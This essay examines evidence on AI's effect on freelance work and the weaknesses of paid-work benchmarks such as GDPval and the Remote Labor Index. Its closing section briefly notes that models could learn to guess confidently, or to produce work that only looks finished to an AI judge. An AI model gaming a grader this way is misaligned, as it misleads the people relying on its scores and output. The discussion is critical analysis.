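OpenAI and Upwork published the study *Work at the Frontier* on 10 November 2026. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) summarises its pay results, which compare jobs of the same type posted in the same month. Fixed budgets were about 52% higher for AI-related jobs, but hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. On hourly contracts, freelancers worked about 41% more hours on AI-related jobs in the first 90 days. The budgets and hours come from different contracts, but together they suggest that clients paid more because the projects were bigger.

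The study does not show that AI caused the difference. Clients with ambitious projects may be more likely both to mention AI and to have large budgets. The pay figures also leave out jobs that clients never posted because a chatbot had done them. They cover people paid for AI-related work, which is nearly the opposite of testing whether AI can do the work alone, as the Remote Labor Index does.

Siddiq and Zhang (2026) came closer to measuring replacement in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*. They followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They gave each line of work an exposure score, which is the share of its tasks that a language model could help someone finish in half the time without loss of quality. Photography scored 0.02, accounting 0.20 and legal translation 0.80.

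They then compared how demand changed in more and less exposed work after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Suppose, with invented numbers, that contracts for translators fell from 100 to 80 and contracts for photographers from 100 to 86. Photographers had little exposure to AI, so their decline is used to estimate the effect of other changes in the market. Without ChatGPT, contracts for translators would have been expected to fall to 86 too, and 80 is about 7% below that.

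Siddiq and Zhang found a fall of about 7.0% in the most exposed work relative to work with no exposure, and of 9.6% in the last four quarters of the study. They also examined what made clients choose one freelancer over another. In exposed work, a freelancer's description, qualifications and reputation contributed less to predicted demand after ChatGPT's release, and price contributed more. They suggest that clients expect AI to even out the quality of the work, so they see less reason to pay for experience.

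Part of that result has a simpler explanation. A profile also shows what a freelancer does, so if clients want fewer translators, a translator's profile will predict fewer contracts even if clients are as choosy as ever about which translator they hire. But two other comparisons support the researchers' interpretation. Freelancers with strong profiles lost more of their advantage in exposed work than in other work, and contracts in exposed work shifted more towards cheaper freelancers.

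This method can show that AI caused the fall only if exposed and unexposed work would otherwise have followed the same trend. The two groups had moved similarly before ChatGPT, which supports that assumption, but another change that affected translation and writing after 2022 could produce the same pattern. The researchers couldn't observe whether clients or freelancers used AI. They also couldn't include people who had closed their accounts, so the true fall in demand may have been larger.

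The exposure scores class audio and music production as unexposed, although audio editing was one of the few kinds of work that AI systems completed on the Remote Labor Index in 2025. If AI also reduced demand in the comparison group, the study understates AI's effect.

Outside the freelance market, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. By September 2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed occupations, after allowing for changes that affected a whole firm, while employment of experienced workers was stable. The paper calls this "consistent with" an effect of AI, but such data cannot prove that AI was the cause. GDPval could not have predicted this difference between younger and experienced workers, because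 it gives one result per occupation and its tasks come from professionals with an average of 14 years of experience.

None of these studies confirms or refutes the benchmark scores. The clearest fall in Upwork contracts was in translation, while the Remote Labor Index consists largely of multimedia work. A direct check would measure how well AI does in many fields and see whether contracts later fell most in the fields where AI had scored highest.

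### Why price is an imperfect measure of progress

Defenders of paid-work tests treat a task's price as proof that somebody wanted the result. But the price falls when AI learns to do the task, so AI progress changes the measure used to track it.

Suppose 1,000 clients a year each pay $200 for a floor plan. AI then brings the price of an acceptable plan down to $5, and 4,000 clients buy one. Total spending falls from $200,000 to $20,000, although the original clients save $195,000 between them and 3,000 others get a plan they would not have bought before. Measuring progress by current spending would therefore show a 90% decline despite these gains. Valuing all 4,000 plans at the old price gives $800,000, which is far too high because most of the new clients would never have paid $200. The Remote Labor Index uses old prices, so as AI improves, its dollar totals will increasingly reflect what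 the projects used to cost.

Price per job can also fall in a growing market. Allwork.Space reports that in Upwork's 2026 workforce index, the number of new generative-AI and creative projects rose by 90% in a year while average earnings per contract fell by 13%. If both figures cover the same contracts, total earnings rose by about 65% (1.90 × 0.87 = 1.65). The average could have fallen because the same work paid less or because jobs were smaller.

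A high price also doesn't mean that a task is hard for AI. Brand and Burnham point out that two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time could cost more than the average Remote Labor Index project, which cost $600 and took a freelancer 29 hours. A score weighted by price reflects both what AI can do and how much society pays for different kinds of work.

Some valuable work is unpaid. Parents look after children, and volunteers write encyclopedia articles and maintain free software that companies depend on. GDPval chose its occupations by their total wages, so this work did not count towards the choice. An AI system that helped people care for elderly relatives at home might do more good than one that drew floor plans, but no test built from wages or invoices would measure that benefit.

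### McCarthy's fruit flies and elephants

Even a perfect measure of economic value might be a bad guide for research. In 1989 McCarthy defended the study of problems with no practical use by saying that geneticists work on fruit flies although elephants are more useful. Fruit flies are easier to study over many generations because they grow from egg to adult in about ten days, while an elephant's pregnancy alone lasts nearly two years.

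Tests on paid work are slow to grade. One comparison on GDPval takes a professional more than an hour. During its training, R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers to questions that a computer could check. Checking that many answers the way GDPval does would take more than 2,600 people a full year, at 2,000 hours each. Developers who want to try out a new learning method need something faster, such as a game or a set of mathematics problems.

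What geneticists learn from flies often applies to other animals, but researchers have to show for each game that what they learn from it applies to other problems. OpenAI's learning method PPO carried over from video games to language models, while Deep Blue's chips were of no use outside chess. McCarthy complained in 1997 that computer chess had turned into fruit-fly racing. His two remarks are compatible, since chess is useful to researchers who want to understand how intelligence works, and much less useful to those who only want a stronger chess program.

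McCarthy's remark is therefore a good defence of using games for experiments, but not of using them to measure economic progress. Someone who wants to know how much paid work AI can do has to test it on paid work.

### The Fields medallists' objection

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, made a related complaint in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published in September 2026. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that AI companies harm mathematics by pushing to solve famous problems as a benchmark, because a solution is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

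A famous open problem in mathematics seems free of the faults that critics find in chess. Nobody invented it for a machine, experts wanted the answer before AI existed, and a computer can often check the proof. The medallists' objection still applies, because people valued such problems partly for the ideas that mathematicians had to develop to solve them. If a machine's proof contains no ideas people can use, mathematicians get the answer but miss much of what they hoped to gain.

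The objection is weaker for most paid work. A client who buys a floor plan wants the plan and doesn't need to know how to draw one. The objection matters more for research, teaching and professional advice, where the buyer often needs the reasoning as well as the result. A doctor who receives a recommendation without reasons can't tell when it doesn't suit a particular patient. Payment shows that the buyer wanted the work, but it may not show which part they valued.

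### Checkable tasks, open-ended tasks and the pace of change

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results can be verified and on open-ended ones. If the paper is right, automatically scored tests measure AI on the kind of task it does best, whether the test is a game or a spreadsheet exercise.

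R1's training fits this view, since its largest gains came on problems that a computer could check. Scores on the Remote Labor Index have also risen, which suggests that models are getting better at open-ended work, although better tools and bigger budgets may explain part of the rise. Test scores don't show whether the gap between checkable and open-ended work is growing, because five points on a mathematics exam and five points on a set of freelance projects are different amounts of progress. To find out, researchers would need to compare checkable and open-ended versions of similar tasks over several generations of models.

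Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. On this view, even a flawless test of AI's capabilities would predict its economic effects poorly. A firm may need to reorganise its records, decide who is responsible for mistakes and retrain its staff before a capable model saves it any money.

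Siddiq and Zhang found that the fall in demand on Upwork grew over time. Either slow adoption or better models would produce this pattern, and their data can't separate the two. Freelance clients can change their habits faster than a hospital or a bank can, so if the pace depends on how quickly organisations adopt AI, effects should appear first on sites such as Upwork.

### Whether developers could repeat the history of chess

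According to Ensmenger, computer chess tournaments rewarded deep search, and programmers abandoned more selective methods that seldom won. Paid-work tests could narrow research in a similar way. *Harder Than the Task* notes that once a benchmark exists, laboratories can "hill-climb" on it, making whatever changes raise the score.

The tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are one-shot, so a model has nobody to ask when a request is unclear. If a client wants a website to look "more modern", a good freelancer would ask what that means, but on these tests asking doesn't improve the model's score. A model trained on such tasks would have no reason to learn when to ask and might learn to guess confidently instead.

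Training a model with an AI judge like the one that overrated GPT-5.5 on the Remote Labor Index would reward work that only looks finished. Human graders can also judge by appearance, and Brand and Burnham could not find out how the tests' organisers got them to think like paying customers instead.

There is little sign so far that models have become specialists in paid-work tests. If developers had trained heavily for GDPval and neglected everything else, its scores should have diverged from those on the other benchmarks, but in Zhu's data from July 2026 they had not. The lack of a separate economic factor weakens the claim that paid-work benchmarks measure something special, but it is also some evidence against such narrow training. However, the same pattern could appear if developers had trained for all 12 benchmarks at once.

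Specialising in paid work would also waste less than specialising in chess did, since a model that can do nothing but draw floor plans to a client's satisfaction can still earn money. The greater danger is that people would take its score as evidence of how well it would do the rest of an architect's job.

Keeping tasks secret only partly prevents developers from training for a test. All the APEX-Agents tasks are public, while the Remote Labor Index withholds most of its projects. But developers can buy similar projects from freelancers on Upwork, as the index's own researchers did, and train on those. To detect such training, testers could commission new projects from clients who have never used Upwork, let the AI system ask those clients questions, and see whether the models' scores drop.
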